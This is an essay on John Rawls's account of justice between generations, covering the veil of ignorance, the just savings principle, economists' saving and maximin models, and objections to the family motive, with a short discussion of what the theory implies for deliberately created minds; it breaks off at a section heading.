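# Rawls on justice between generations, and what it implies for minds we choose to create

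## Rawls's social contract and the people who do not exist yet

Justice between generations concerns what people alive at one time owe to those who will live later, including how much wealth a society should save for them and in what condition it should leave the natural world. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) shaped much of the modern discussion with *A Theory of Justice* (1971, later revised). Only a small part of the book deals with future people. That part rests on a theory he developed for people who are all alive at the same time, and much of the later debate is about whether the theory can be extended to future generations.

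### The original position

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) makes the old idea of a social contract more abstract. Hobbes and Locke had used the idea to work out which governments have legitimate authority. Rawls uses it to find principles for the basic structure of society, meaning the constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, which together greatly affect how anyone's life will go. He imagines people meeting as equals to agree on those principles once and for all. He calls this meeting the original position and the people in it the parties. No such meeting ever took place, and his argument does not need one. Anyone can enter the original position at any time by arguing for principles under the restrictions that bind the parties.

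The main restriction is the veil of ignorance. The parties do not know their class, talents, religion or attitude to risk, how rich their society is, or which generation they belong to. They do have general knowledge, including economics and the laws of human psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains why they must know so little about themselves by comparing them with Locke's contractors, who know exactly who they are. Under Locke's contract, women and propertyless men might rationally give up their political rights to get the benefits of living under a government, and the inequality they started with would become part of the constitution.

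Rawls also makes the parties mutually disinterested, meaning that they take no interest in one another's interests. This does not make them selfish. A party may find, once the veil lifts, that she is a devoted parent or a missionary, and she wants to protect whatever she will then care about. Rawls wants a theory of justice that does not depend on strong natural affection, and he points out that benevolent parties would be hard to reason about, since someone would have to say how benevolent they are.

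Because the parties do not know their own aims, they judge outcomes by primary goods, the things people need whatever their aims: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. The social bases of self-respect are features of institutions, such as equal citizenship, that let people feel their plans are worth pursuing. The parties assume that they would prefer more primary goods to less.

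### A tax, with and without the veil

Rawls gives the example of a tax to pay for welfare. A man who knows he is rich may find it rational to propose that such taxes are unjust, and a man who knows he is poor will probably propose the opposite. To see what the veil does, take an invented society with one richer and one poorer position, and three possible rules. One rule, complete levelling, leaves little to share because it gives nobody much reason to work.

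| Rule | Richer position | Poorer position |
|---|---|---|
| No welfare tax | 100 | 10 |
| Moderate tax | 70 | 30 |
| Tax until incomes are equal | 20 | 20 |

With full knowledge, the richer party insists on no tax and the poorer one on the moderate tax, and whoever has more power wins. Behind the veil, neither knows which column is theirs. Rawls has the parties begin from equal shares, since no one can expect more and no one has a reason to take less. The moderate tax gives both positions more than equal incomes would, and because Rawls assumes that the parties feel no envy, neither objects to the gap. Abolishing the tax would give the richer position 30 more and take 20 from the poorer one. Anyone who might turn out to be poor has grounds to refuse, so the parties stop at the moderate tax. They are still self-interested, but each has to protect her interests in both positions because she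 could end up in either.

The parties choose principles for institutions rather than particular taxes, and Rawls argues that they would choose two. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the vote. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and work to the greatest benefit of the worst off. This last condition is the difference principle, which picks out the middle row of the table. The first principle has priority, so once a society can sustain the basic liberties, it may not trade them away for more income.

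The reasoning resembles maximin, a rule from decision theory that selects the option with the best worst outcome. The worst outcomes in the table are 10, 30 and 20, so maximin selects the moderate tax. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist John Harsanyi thought this was the wrong rule. He held that someone who has no idea which position she will occupy should treat each as equally likely and choose the option with the highest average. The averages are 55, 50 and 20, so if the numbers measure how well each life goes, the parties should abolish the tax under Harsanyi's rule.

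Rawls concedes that maximin is a poor guide to most choices, and he gives a counterexample in which one option pays either nothing or *n* and the other pays either 1/*n* or 1. As *n* grows, it becomes absurd to insist on the second option for its tiny guaranteed minimum. He thinks the rule makes sense when the chooser has no sound basis for probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum she can secure, and faces alternatives with outcomes she could hardly accept. He later decided that the first of these conditions mattered least. So in the example, a lot depends on what kind of life 10 represents. Harsanyi's gamble looks reasonable if 10 is a modest but decent living, but not if it is serfdom, and Rawls objects that the utilitarian principles offer no guarantee against something of that kind. The choice is also permanent, so a party who gambles and loses cannot choose again.

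The parties also assume that everyone will keep to whatever they agree, and they judge each principle by what would happen if everyone did. This assumption of full compliance (Rawls usually writes "strict compliance") will be important later. To support it, he stipulates that the parties are capable of a sense of justice and that they all know this about each other.

### Who can claim justice, and under what conditions

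The principles protect those whom Rawls calls moral persons, meaning beings with two capacities, not necessarily good people. The first is the capacity to form and pursue a conception of the good, a plan of what makes life worthwhile. The second is the capacity for a sense of justice, an effective desire to act on fair principles. He later called these capacities the two moral powers. His summary is "Those who can give justice are owed justice."

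Rawls sets a low threshold for the moral powers, and everyone above it has an equal claim to basic rights, just as every point inside a circle is equally inside it, however near the edge. Someone who is better at judging fairness does not get more liberty. Infants have full protection because the capacity counts even before it is developed. Rawls says that having the moral powers is enough for a claim to justice, but he leaves open whether it is necessary. He thinks animals fall outside strict justice, though their capacity for pleasure and pain still gives people duties of compassion towards them.

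Rawls holds that questions of justice arise only under certain conditions, even among the right kind of creatures. He calls these conditions the circumstances of justice and takes them largely from David Hume. In these circumstances, many individuals live at the same time in the same territory. They are similar enough in strength and intelligence that none can dominate the rest, and each is open to attack or obstruction by the others. Resources are moderately scarce, with enough to make cooperation worthwhile but not enough to meet every demand. People have different plans and make competing claims. Without these conditions, he says, there would be no occasion for justice, just as there would be none for physical courage without danger to life and limb.

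### What time changes

If the two people in the tax example live a century apart, the earlier one can leave the later one schools and working institutions, or debts and exhausted soil. The later one cannot give anything back for a good inheritance, or strike, sue or refuse to trade over a bad one. Rawls writes that "actual economic benefits flow only in one direction." Kant had found it disconcerting that earlier generations should labour on a building which only the last would have the luck to live in, and the Russian writer Alexander Herzen called human development a kind of chronological unfairness. Rawls answers that the order of generations is a natural fact, which is neither just nor unjust, and that only what institutions do about such facts can be unjust.

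Still, the one-way flow between generations undermines two of Rawls's circumstances of justice. Moderate scarcity and conflicting claims remain, but people a century apart do not live at the same time, and they are not roughly equal, because the earlier person has all the power. Later people therefore cannot have a claim if the circumstances of justice decide who can have one, but they qualify as easily as anyone now living if the test is the two moral powers. Rawls clearly wants them to qualify, since he says that people in different generations have duties to one another just as contemporaries do. He also denies that dividing goods according to what each side can threaten is a conception of justice at all. That fits badly with leaving later people out because they cannot threaten anyone, and I think the book never quite settles how the two tests relate.

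The veil of ignorance also fails between generations. In the tax example, ignorance keeps the parties from favouring themselves because each might turn out to be the person whom a bad rule would hurt. Rawls, however, has all the parties belong to one generation without knowing which (the present time of entry interpretation). They may discover that their ancestors left them nothing, and no agreement of theirs can change that. But they can decline to save for later generations and lose nothing by it. Rawls admits that saving is the one case in which the veil fails to stop the parties from favouring themselves. Full compliance is also a more demanding assumption here, because the living cannot hold the dead to a bargain.

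### Existence, number and nature

All of this treats later people as a given. Someone deciding how much to save can normally assume that there will be successors, roughly how many there will be, and that they will be humans with human needs. A person or institution that creates new beings can decide each of these things, at least in part. The clearest case is a created mind, a being that has moral claims and whose existence and character others decided. Artificial minds would be the main example, but parents who select an embryo already have a little of the same power.

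Existence is the clearest of the three. Couples decide whether to have a child, but no ordinary generation decides collectively whether there will be a next one. The makers of an artificial mind can choose not to make it. If they make it and it has a hard life, it is not obvious that they have made it worse off, since it would otherwise never have existed (the non-identity problem). The question of how much to save for later generations is simpler, because those generations will exist anyway and the only issue is what they will inherit.

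Rawls discusses population size in his own book because laws and institutions affect how large families are and when people marry. He uses it to argue against classical utilitarianism, the view that society should maximise total well-being. A thousand people with an average well-being of 10 make a total of 10,000, while three thousand with an average of 4 make 12,000, so the classical view favours the larger society even though its members are worse off on average. It will go on favouring growth however low the average gets, as long as the average falls slowly enough. Rawls thinks the parties would reject this and want some floor under average welfare, because each of them is thinking about the life she will lead in whichever society results and assumes that she will be in it.

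Choosing what later beings are like affects Rawls's theory most deeply. Rawls lists a "reasonable genetic policy" among the questions between generations that the veil should cover, so he did not regard human nature as entirely fixed. But his parties reason from the laws of human psychology, and they use primary goods because they know what human beings generally need. A maker who chooses a being's psychology also chooses some of the facts they reason from. The maker might even choose whether the being has the two moral powers, and so whether it meets the condition that Rawls thinks sufficient for a claim to equal justice.

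Rawls discusses an extreme version of this choice, in which an all-powerful god picking the best possible world must choose even the general facts of nature. He sets this "ethics of creation" aside as beyond human comprehension. He argues that a problem of choice has a definite answer only if some constraints are fixed and the choosers already have some inclinations. People who make minds are far from the god's position, because physics and most of economics are fixed for them and they have many inclinations of their own. But they also differ from ordinary savers, because they can shape the psychology of the later beings. It is hard to say in advance how much of the argument for a definite choice still applies when only that psychology is open.

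The formal requirements on principles also do not rule out a very one-sided answer. Rawls mentions Locke's view that a person created by another, in the theological sense, must obey their creator, and he finds this principle perfectly general in form. If human makers may not claim the same authority over what they make, the reason must come from elsewhere in the theory, most likely from the veil of ignorance.

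The question is whether people who already exist can settle by agreement what they owe to later beings when they also decide whether those beings will exist, how many there will be, and what they will be like.

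## 1971: present time of entry, family ties and the just savings principle

In 1971 Rawls took up only the simplest part of this problem. He assumed that later generations would exist and have ordinary human needs, and asked how much each generation must save for them. Most of his answer is in sections 44 and 45 of *A Theory of Justice*, and it is easier to follow when compared with the utilitarian answer he wanted to avoid.

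### Ramsey's utilitarian answer

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. Like a classical utilitarian, he looked for the plan that produces the most enjoyment over all future time. To keep the problem manageable, he assumed a community that lasts for ever and never changes in size, where no war or earthquake destroys what has been built up and no later generation selfishly consumes the savings. This last assumption is his version of full compliance. In the main part of the paper he refused to discount later enjoyments, a practice he called "ethically indefensible" and blamed on a weak imagination.

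Many different plans produce infinite total enjoyment over endless time, so we cannot rank them by their totals. Ramsey avoided this problem by measuring how far each moment falls short of Bliss, his name for the highest rate of enjoyment the economy could ever reach or approach. The best plan minimizes the sum of these shortfalls.

The economist John Maynard Keynes showed him a quick way to the solution. Suppose the community saves *z* pounds a year and considers spending one pound more. It gains the enjoyment that an extra pound buys, *u*. But it now needs 1/*z* of a year longer to reach the point it would otherwise have reached, so its whole approach to Bliss runs 1/*z* of a year late. If *B* is Bliss and *U* is the present rate of enjoyment, the delay costs (*B* − *U*)/*z*. Under the best plan the gain equals the cost, which gives

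*z* × *u* = *B* − *U*

So a community should save a lot while it is far from Bliss and while an extra pound of spending adds little to its enjoyment. Ramsey gives the example of a family with £500 a year. He puts Bliss at 8 units of enjoyment and supposes that spending £200 gives the family 3 units, with an extra pound adding about a sixtieth of a unit. If the family spends £200 and saves £300, both sides of the equation equal 5 (300 × 1/60 and 8 − 3). It should therefore save 60 per cent of its income, which Ramsey admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

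The economist Kenneth Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, reached a similar figure with a simpler model, in which output is proportional to capital. The best share of income to save is then 1/θ, where θ is about the percentage by which the value of an extra pound falls when consumption rises by 1 per cent. Arrow cites estimates that put θ at 1.5 or less, so in this model a society should save at least two thirds of its income. He called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain" on the present generation.

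He explains the source of the strain with an example adapted from another economist, Tjalling Koopmans. A society lives on goods that perish at once, so nobody can save. Then the first generation alone gets a chance to invest, and each unit it gives up yields a small extra amount for every later generation. However small that amount is, an infinite number of people receive it, so their combined gains outweigh the first generation's loss. The first generation therefore ought to keep giving up more as long as it has any income left.

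Arrow's formula also has no term for how rich the society is, so a generation that starts with almost nothing has to save the same share as its wealthy descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) runs this kind of model with parameter values that three economists had used in work on climate change. Assuming a 5 per cent return on investment, it gets savings rates of 67, 40 and 98 per cent. The 40 per cent rate comes from discounting future well-being by 3 per cent a year, and the 98 per cent rate from hardly discounting it at all. A society would have to save that 98 per cent however little capital it began with.

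Mogensen, in *The good news about just saving*, reads Rawls's account of saving as in large part a reply to this tradition. Rawls cites Ramsey's paper and complains that utilitarianism may demand heavy sacrifices from poor generations for the sake of later ones that are far better off. He thinks the problem gets worse if population can vary, since more capital can support more people. He had already refused to let large gains to some people make up for losses to others within one society, and he finds such trade-offs even harder to justify between generations. He doubts that anyone can state the right rate of saving precisely, but he thinks a theory of justice should at least rule out such extremes.

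### Why the difference principle gives no help

Rawls reaches the question of saving through welfare policy. The difference principle requires a society to set its social minimum, the income the worst off receive from wages and government transfers combined, as high as it can. A higher minimum needs higher taxes, which at some point either damage the economy so much that the worst off begin to lose, or leave too little for investment. To decide how much is too little, we need to know how much investment the present generation owes to later ones.

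We can test whether the difference principle also settles that by applying it to generations instead of social classes. Our example is an invented society with three generations and three possible plans.

| Plan | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Modest saving | 9 | 13 | 18 |
| Heavy saving | 6 | 18 | 30 |

The worst outcomes are 10, 9 and 6, so maximin selects no saving. The result does not depend on these numbers, because in a growing economy the first generation is the poorest, and anything it saves makes it poorer. In the earlier tax example the richer person could hand over some income, but the third generation cannot send anything back to the first. A society that applied the difference principle this way would stay where it started, even if it was too poor to run courts and schools. Rawls says in the revised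 edition that the principle would require either no saving or too little to make the equal liberties effective for everyone. He concludes that it does not apply between generations.

The totals in the table are 30, 40 and 54, so a utilitarian who went by the totals would choose heavy saving. Rawls wants a principle that would select something like the middle row, and he wants the parties to have their own reason to choose that principle.

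### Who takes part in the agreement

One way to give the parties a reason to save would be to bring every generation into the original position. Rawls considers a general assembly of everyone who will ever live, and a larger one of everyone who could ever live. In the first, the parties would not know which generation they belonged to, so one who voted against saving might turn out to belong to the third generation and get 10 instead of 18. Rawls concedes that with all actual generations represented, he would not need to change anything else in the theory.

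Rawls still rejects the idea because it would "stretch fantasy too far" and the original position, which real people are supposed to be able to reason from, would stop being a natural guide to intuition. This argument is weak as it stands, since it is not obviously harder to imagine a party from the year 2300 than a party who has forgotten her own religion and talents. Brandstedt (2016), in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, gives a stronger reason when he points out that some of the principles under consideration would threaten the existence of the people negotiating over them.

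Rawls therefore adopts the present time of entry interpretation, in which all the parties belong to one generation. Suppose a generation has 100 if earlier generations saved and 60 if they did not, and saving for its successors would reduce what it has by 10.

| | Earlier generations saved | Earlier generations did not save |
|---|---|---|
| **The parties' generation saves** | 90 | 50 |
| **The parties' generation does not save** | 100 | 60 |

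The parties do not know which column they are in, but in either one they are 10 better off if they refuse to save. Rawls writes that "earlier generations have saved or they have not", and nothing the parties agree on can alter what happened. So they adopt the principle that nobody has a duty to save for posterity. Later generations would suffer from it, but none of the parties will turn out to belong to one.

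Brandstedt compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each generation gets 90 if they all save (except the first, which inherits nothing) and 60 if none does.

Mogensen calls this a dominance argument because one option is better in every possible state of the world. Such arguments can go badly wrong. Someone who enjoys smoking would rather smoke whether or not he is going to get lung cancer, but that is no reason to start, because smoking affects whether he gets it. In Rawls's case, the parties' decision cannot cause their ancestors to have saved, and he takes that to be enough for the argument to work. Gustafsson and Mogensen dispute this step in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance* (2025). They argue that the parties should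 choose based on what their decision would be evidence of, rather than what it would cause.

### Family ties

Rawls could have avoided the zero-saving result by stipulating that the parties already have duties to their descendants. He does not, because he wants all duties to come from the agreement, and this stipulation would assume one from the start. Instead, he changes what the parties care about.

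Under this motivational assumption, the parties represent continuing lines of claims. Rawls describes them as deputies for a kind of everlasting moral agent, though their goodwill need not extend beyond two generations. He usually pictures them as heads of families, such as fathers who care about their sons, but says this picture is optional. He does require that each party cares about someone in the next generation, and that everyone in the next generation has someone in the present one who cares about them. Different parties care about different people, so their interests still conflict and they still need principles of justice. Because each generation is linked in this way to the next, and the veil hides which generation is choosing, Rawls thinks that every generation's interests are looked after.

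Suppose, as in the table, that when one generation saves 10, the next is 40 better off (the difference between the two columns). A father who gives his son's gains more than a quarter of the weight he gives his own losses will now agree to save, and a father who gives them less will still refuse. Whether the parties save therefore depends on how much they care, which Rawls never specifies, although the same difficulty had made him wary of benevolent parties.

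Rawls openly says that he alters the motivation of the parties because, in the case of saving, the veil of ignorance "fails to secure the desired result". Shortly afterwards, while defending the veil, he says that he wants to define the original position "so that we get the desired solution". This is less damaging than it sounds, because part of his method is to adjust the set-up and our convictions about justice until they fit each other. He also has a reason for the veil that does not depend on the result, which is that people should not be able to tailor principles to the accidents of their birth. His reasons for the family ties are weaker. He says that the modification seems natural enough and that he had already used it in his argument for equal liberty.

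The assumption also fits poorly with the rest of the theory. In the same section that introduces it, Rawls says a conception of justice should not presuppose extensive ties of natural sentiment. He can reply that the parties are still indifferent to one another and care only about third parties, and that the sentiment he needs is not extensive. This reply makes the theory consistent, but does not explain why it should allow affection for children but not for neighbours. Mogensen calls the assumption ad hoc, and Rawls later replaced it.

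### The just savings principle

Parties who care about their successors have a reason to agree on a savings principle. Rawls describes a rule that sets how much a generation must add to society's capital at each level of wealth and development. He counts knowledge, culture and skills as capital, along with factories and machines. In the revised edition he calls the rule a schedule of rates and allows that it may give a range for each level. Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, quotes a later definition in which the rule sets the fraction of the social product to be saved at any given level of wealth.

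A poor society need only save at a low rate, because saving is hard when people have little to live on. A richer one must save more, because the real burden is lighter. Once just institutions are firmly in place, the net saving required falls to zero, and only upkeep is owed. With invented figures, the schedule might require 3 per cent from a poor farming society and 12 per cent from an industrial one that is not yet fully just. Rawls gives no figures, and thinks that for the time being nobody can.

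To find the savings rate for a given stage, the parties ask how much they would be willing to set aside for their children and how much they would feel entitled to claim from their own parents. A party might settle on 4 per cent when thinking only as a parent, and feel entitled to 10 when thinking as a child. He then looks for a figure that seems fair from both sides, allowing for each generation being better off than the last. When the parties have done this for every stage, they have a complete principle. Rawls says that if every generation follows it, none can complain about any other, however far apart they are.

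The parties must also assume that all other generations will save at the same rates. If every generation follows the rule the parties choose, only two of the four outcomes in the zero-saving table are possible for generations after the first, 90 if the rule requires saving and 60 if it does not. Purely self-interested parties would therefore prefer the rule that requires saving. In 1971 Rawls seems not to have noticed that this assumption almost makes the family ties unnecessary.

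Every generation except the first inherits something and passes on what Rawls calls a fair equivalent, so it gains from the arrangement even though it cannot repay the people who saved for it. The first generation saves but inherits nothing, so in 1971 Rawls relies on its concern for its children to explain why it would accept the principle.

Rawls reworked this part for the revised edition and is clearer there about what the reasoning can exclude. The parties will avoid very high savings rates at the early stages, because they must be able to accept the principle in good faith even if their society turns out to be poor. They will also want every generation to save something, except in special circumstances, because they are better off if their predecessors saved. These two limits still allow a great many savings schedules.

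### What the saving is for

*Are generational savings unjust?* (Gaspart and Gosseries, 2007) calls the two parts of the schedule the accumulation phase and the steady-state stage. In the accumulation phase, each generation must leave more capital than it received. In the steady state, it must maintain just institutions and their material base. It need not add anything, and the children of a just society have no claim of justice to be richer than their parents. Maintenance can still take a good deal of work, because machines wear out and every generation has to train new teachers and judges.

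Ramsey's community also stops saving if it reaches its goal, but his goal differs from Rawls's. Ramsey's is the highest rate of enjoyment that the economy can provide, which a community may approach forever without reaching. Rawls's is a society with enough material wealth to support just institutions and make its liberties worth having. He thinks a fairly modest average income could be enough. People want meaningful work in free association with others, he says, and beyond some point more wealth is likely to be a distraction or a temptation to emptiness. Citizens may still choose to save more than justice requires to pay for grand projects.

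Picchio describes this as a sufficientarian view, on which justice requires that people have enough, not as much as possible. He thinks Rawls made it look more secure than it is by giving the parties no rival savings principles to consider. Given alternatives, he argues, they would choose a principle that requires growth to continue from generation to generation. The objection has some force, because the stopping point does not result from the bargaining between parents and children. Rawls has the parties choose the savings principle only after they have agreed on principles for institutions, and those earlier principles determine what the saving is for.

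Because the goal is fixed in this way, the principle also limits what anyone can ask of a generation. Rawls applies this limit to a remark by Keynes, who held that the vast accumulation of capital before the First World War could never have happened in a society that divided its wealth equally. The new rich of the nineteenth century preferred investing to spending, and general living standards rose as a result. Keynes could be read as defending the poverty of one generation of workers for the comfort of later people, but Rawls thinks he could instead be claiming that the workers themselves would have been even worse off under any other arrangement that was really available. Rawls does not say whether that was true, but he holds that only an argument of this kind could excuse breaking the limit, because it appeals to the interests of the people who bear the injustice.

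Within a generation, the savings principle restricts the difference principle, which in its full form carries the proviso "consistent with the just savings principle". For example, the savings principle would forbid a government from raising the poorest group's income from 27 to 30 by cancelling investment that it owes to later generations. In Picchio's complete ordering, the basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity come before just saving, which comes before the difference principle. To keep the interests of the poor in view, Rawls has representatives of the worst off in each generation set the savings rate. The worst off normally contribute by supporting policies that give up some immediate benefit so that the worst off in later generations can live better. They do not have to invest money themselves.

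### No discount for time alone

Section 45 deals with pure time preference, which means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a benefit a hundred years from now counts for about 37 per cent of the same benefit today. Rawls rejects pure time preference, as did Ramsey and, before him, the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick argued that a person is irrational if he neglects his old age merely because it is far off, and he extended this reasoning to society as a whole. Rawls cannot use that argument, because he denies that principles for a society are an extension of rational choice for one person.

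Rawls's own argument relies on the veil of ignorance. If the parties discounted the future because it seems less important from where they stand, they would have to admit that the present will seem less important to people in the future. They have no reason to prefer today's discount to the one that later people would apply looking back. Since the parties take up the standpoint of every period and do not know their own, they cannot consistently agree to a principle that favours any one period. Rawls thinks that when the living discount the future in practice, they are taking advantage of their position in time.

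This still allows some kinds of discounting. A society may give a future benefit less weight because the benefit might never arrive, and it may use an interest rate to ration its investment funds. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, propose weighting future generations by the probability that humanity survives long enough for them to exist. This discounts for risk but treats everyone who does exist equally, so it is compatible with what Rawls says about time.

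Rawls also saw that utilitarians could use time preference to lower the savings rates their theory required, and he objected. He says that time preference has no intrinsic ethical appeal, and that someone who needs it to get an acceptable result has probably started from the wrong principle. Arrow later used it in this way. He thought it reasonable in itself to treat all generations alike, but he could not accept the savings rates that followed, so he concluded that the pure rate of time preference must be positive, at perhaps 1 per cent. Rawls would keep equal treatment and stop adding together the gains of different people. That seems the better response if the problem is that a very large number of small gains can justify almost any sacrifice. But Arrow could fairly answer that Rawls had also adjusted an assumption to get the result he wanted, by giving the parties family ties.

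The family ties also conflict with the ban on time preference, because parties whose goodwill extends only to their children and grandchildren favour nearer generations over distant ones. Rawls needs the veil of ignorance to cancel this preference by making the parties consider the same relationship between parents and children at every stage of history.

Rawls ends the section with the objection that it is undemocratic to resist voters who clearly want to save less than justice requires. He agrees that a democratic government has no authority to override the electorate on how much to save, because a government with that power would usually do more harm than good. But the electorate can be wrong, and it may do irreversible damage. Citizens who believe it is doing so may use civil disobedience or conscientious refusal, and even an official may try to get round the policy, without ceasing to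 be democrats. Rawls adds that a public decision about saving is more open to question because the people it would injure are not there to object.

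## 1973 to 1977: objections to the family motive

Rawls had the parties care about their successors so that they would agree to save, but he never said how much they care. In the 1970s several economists modeled his assumption, and to do so they had to assign a figure to how much the parties care.

An invented case shows how much that figure matters. One generation has 10 units of goods. The next will have 10 of its own in any case, and each unit that the first generation saves becomes 2 units for the second. Utility is logarithmic, so an extra unit does less for people who already have a lot: it is worth about 1/10 to someone with 10 units and 1/20 to someone with 20. The first generation also counts its successor's utility, multiplied by a weight *w*. When it starts to save, it loses 1/10 per unit and its successor gains twice that, so saving is worthwhile only if *w* is above one half.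 From there on, the best amount to save is

(10*w* − 5)/(*w* + 1)

| Weight on the successor | First generation saves | First generation keeps | Second generation has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.625 | 9.375 | 11.25 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

The rows differ only in how much the first generation cares, so the assumed affection determines the duty. Anyone who finds 2.5 too heavy a burden can assume parents who care less. Rawls's best reply is his two-sided test, in which the parties compare what they would give their children with what they would feel entitled to claim from their own parents. But if that feeling of entitlement depends on how much parents care, the weight given to affection still determines the duty. If it depends on a view about what is fair, then that view sets the savings rate, and affection only explains why the parties discuss saving at all.

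### Maximin when parents care

Arrow built a model of this kind in 1973, and Suga and Udagawa (2007) restate it in *Axiomatic Re-examination of the Maximin Principle in Arrow-Dasgupta Economy*. Each generation consumes part of a society's stock of one good and invests the rest. Every unit invested grows into γ units for the next generation, with γ greater than 1. In the simplest version, a generation's well-being is the utility of its own consumption plus *w* times the utility of its successor's consumption. Maximin selects the path on which the worst-off generation does as well as possible. Rawls had refused to apply maximin between generations, and the model in effect tests whether maximin gives better results once parents care about their children.

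In 1974 Robert Solow studied what happens when generations feel no affection for one another and the only rule is to make the worst-off generation as well off as possible. Hamilton (1995) reports that Solow proved, under certain assumptions about production, that there is a highest level of consumption that can be held constant even when natural resources are finite. The rule stops early generations from living at the expense of later ones, but a society that starts poor stays poor because the rule does not let a poor generation save to make later ones richer.

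With affection, saving becomes worthwhile when *w* times γ is greater than 1, which in the example means a weight above one half. Suppose the society starts with a stock of 20 and whatever it invests doubles. If each generation consumes 10 and invests 10, the stock stays at 20. Under Arrow's theorem, with a weight of 1, the first generation consumes 7.5 and invests 12.5, so the second inherits 25. The second then consumes 15 and invests 10, so the third starts again with 20. Consumption follows a sawtooth pattern, alternating between 7.5 and 15 for ever. The second generation has to consume what it gains because its parents saved so that it would consume more.

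Arrow doubted that the sawtooth pattern "corresponds to any intuitive idea of justice", in a remark quoted in *Intertemporal Justice*, the HET Website's guide to the economics of the subject. It is hard to see why every second generation should live on half of what its parents had.

### Whether the children keep to the plan

Later generations would also have reason to abandon the plan. With a weight of 1 and logarithmic utility, a generation ranks outcomes by multiplying its own consumption by its successor's. Constant consumption scores 100 (10 × 10) and the alternating path scores 112.5 for everyone. But if the second generation, with its stock of 25, applies maximin afresh, it gets the original plan scaled up by a quarter, in which it consumes 9.375 and its successor can consume 18.75. That raises its score from 112.5 to about 176, so it drops the old plan. The first generation gave up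 2.5 units so that the second could consume 15, but the second consumes only 9.375. The first generation's score falls to about 70, below the 100 it would have had if nobody had saved extra.

Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. Suga and Udagawa, in *Characterization of the Maximin Choice Function in a Simple Dynamic Economy*, credit Partha Dasgupta with showing in 1974 that maximin leads to such plans. Simmons (1975), in *Intertemporal Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, describes the alternative that Dasgupta explored, an equilibrium in which each generation chooses the savings rate that suits it best, taking the rates of all the others as given, so that none gains by changing its rate.

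Simmons notes, however, that the result may be Pareto inefficient, meaning that another path would be better for at least one generation and worse for none. In the example with a weight of 1, each generation invests half its stock and consumption stays at 10 for ever. Everyone scores 100, but the alternating path would give everyone 112.5. Parents don't save more because their child would invest half of any addition, and they count only what the child consumes.

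In 1978 the economist Guillermo Calvo criticised this way of modelling affection. In his version, as the HET Website explains, a parent cares about the child's whole well-being, which includes the child's concern for the grandchild, and so on down the line. Calvo proved that maximin can then produce a plan that later generations will keep. Leininger (1985), in *Rawls' Maximin Criterion and Time-Consistency*, found that in a wider class of models, later generations may or may not follow the best plan.

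The next table applies all these approaches to the invented society with a stock of 20 and, except in the first row, a weight of 0.6.

| Approach | Consumption of the first four generations |
|---|---|
| Maximin without affection | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Arrow's maximin path | 9.4, 11.3, 9.4, 11.3 |
| Dasgupta's equilibrium | 12.5, 9.4, 7.0, 5.3 |
| Calvo's version | 8.0, 9.6, 11.5, 13.8 |

Parents who care equally strongly can leave each generation richer or poorer than the last, depending on exactly what they care about and what they expect their children to do.

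Rawls could answer that none of these is his principle. His schedule asks more of a society as it grows richer, until just institutions are in place, while on Arrow's path the richer generations run down what the poorer ones built up. He could add that under full compliance the second generation would not change the plan. This answer is weaker, because anyone is supposed to be able to enter the original position at any time, so the second generation should still find a savings plan right when it works through the argument itself. The models also show a gap in his account, since he never said whether a party who cares about her children must also care about what they will care about.

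### How far family feeling reaches

In *Justice and Future Generations* (1976), the philosopher D. Clayton Hubin points out the same gap and asks what stops the parties from agreeing to save just enough for the next two generations. Reusing Rawls's own argument, they could say that earlier people have either saved or not, and that either way this rule is best for the parties and the descendants they care about.

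The obvious reply is that the parties' children will love their own children, who will love theirs, so concern for the next generation extends to all the later ones. Hubin finds much merit in this reply but thinks Rawls cannot use it, because it requires the parties to consider what their children will want in real life. If they may do that, he sees no reason why they should not also consider what they themselves will want, and most people want their children to do well. Parties without any special feelings would then agree to save, and Rawls would not need the motivational assumption.

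Rawls has a better answer than Hubin allows, at least for capital. Whatever rule the parties choose binds every generation. If each generation must provide for the next two, machines and schools keep accumulating even though nobody looks far ahead. But this does not work for things that people can only use up. Suppose a mine holds enough ore for ten generations. Parents who look two generations ahead may use eight generations' worth themselves and leave two, so the fourth generation gets nothing. Hubin makes this point about natural resources in general, and adds that failing to save them must eventually undermine the accumulation of capital too, since capital depends on them.

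Slow harms are at least as difficult. If people bury waste that will leak in three hundred years, their children and grandchildren are safe. The parties might turn out to live at the time of the leak, but by Rawls's reasoning, their choice cannot change whether earlier people buried the waste. Forrester (2016) writes in *The problem of the future in postwar Anglo-American political philosophy* that philosophers worried about the environment came to see this as a limit of the theory, and cites the political philosopher Brian Barry, writing in 1977. Rawls relied on family ties and discussed saving goods, while these philosophers wanted a theory about preventing harm, often to people in the remote future.

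In 1971 Rawls could have pointed to what he called natural duties, such as the duty not to injure others and the duty to support just institutions, which bind people even if they have promised nothing. Forster (2019) argues in *Rawlsian Justice* that these duties account for most of what we owe to future people, and that they make the motivational assumption unnecessary. They would certainly cover buried waste. But Rawls also has the parties choose the principles of natural duty. Parties who belong to one generation and care about two more could favour themselves here as well, by agreeing to a duty not to injure anyone who will be alive within the next sixty years.

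Hubin also calls the assumption a slippery slope. If the parties may care about their families, he asks why they may not care about fellow members of other associations, and why their concern should stop after one or two generations rather than extend to three. The question about associations has a fair answer, since Rawls needs a tie that joins each generation to the next everywhere and at every stage of history, and the tie between parents and children is the obvious candidate. But the assumption still looks ad hoc, because the parties otherwise take no interest in one another.

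### People without children, and children without anyone

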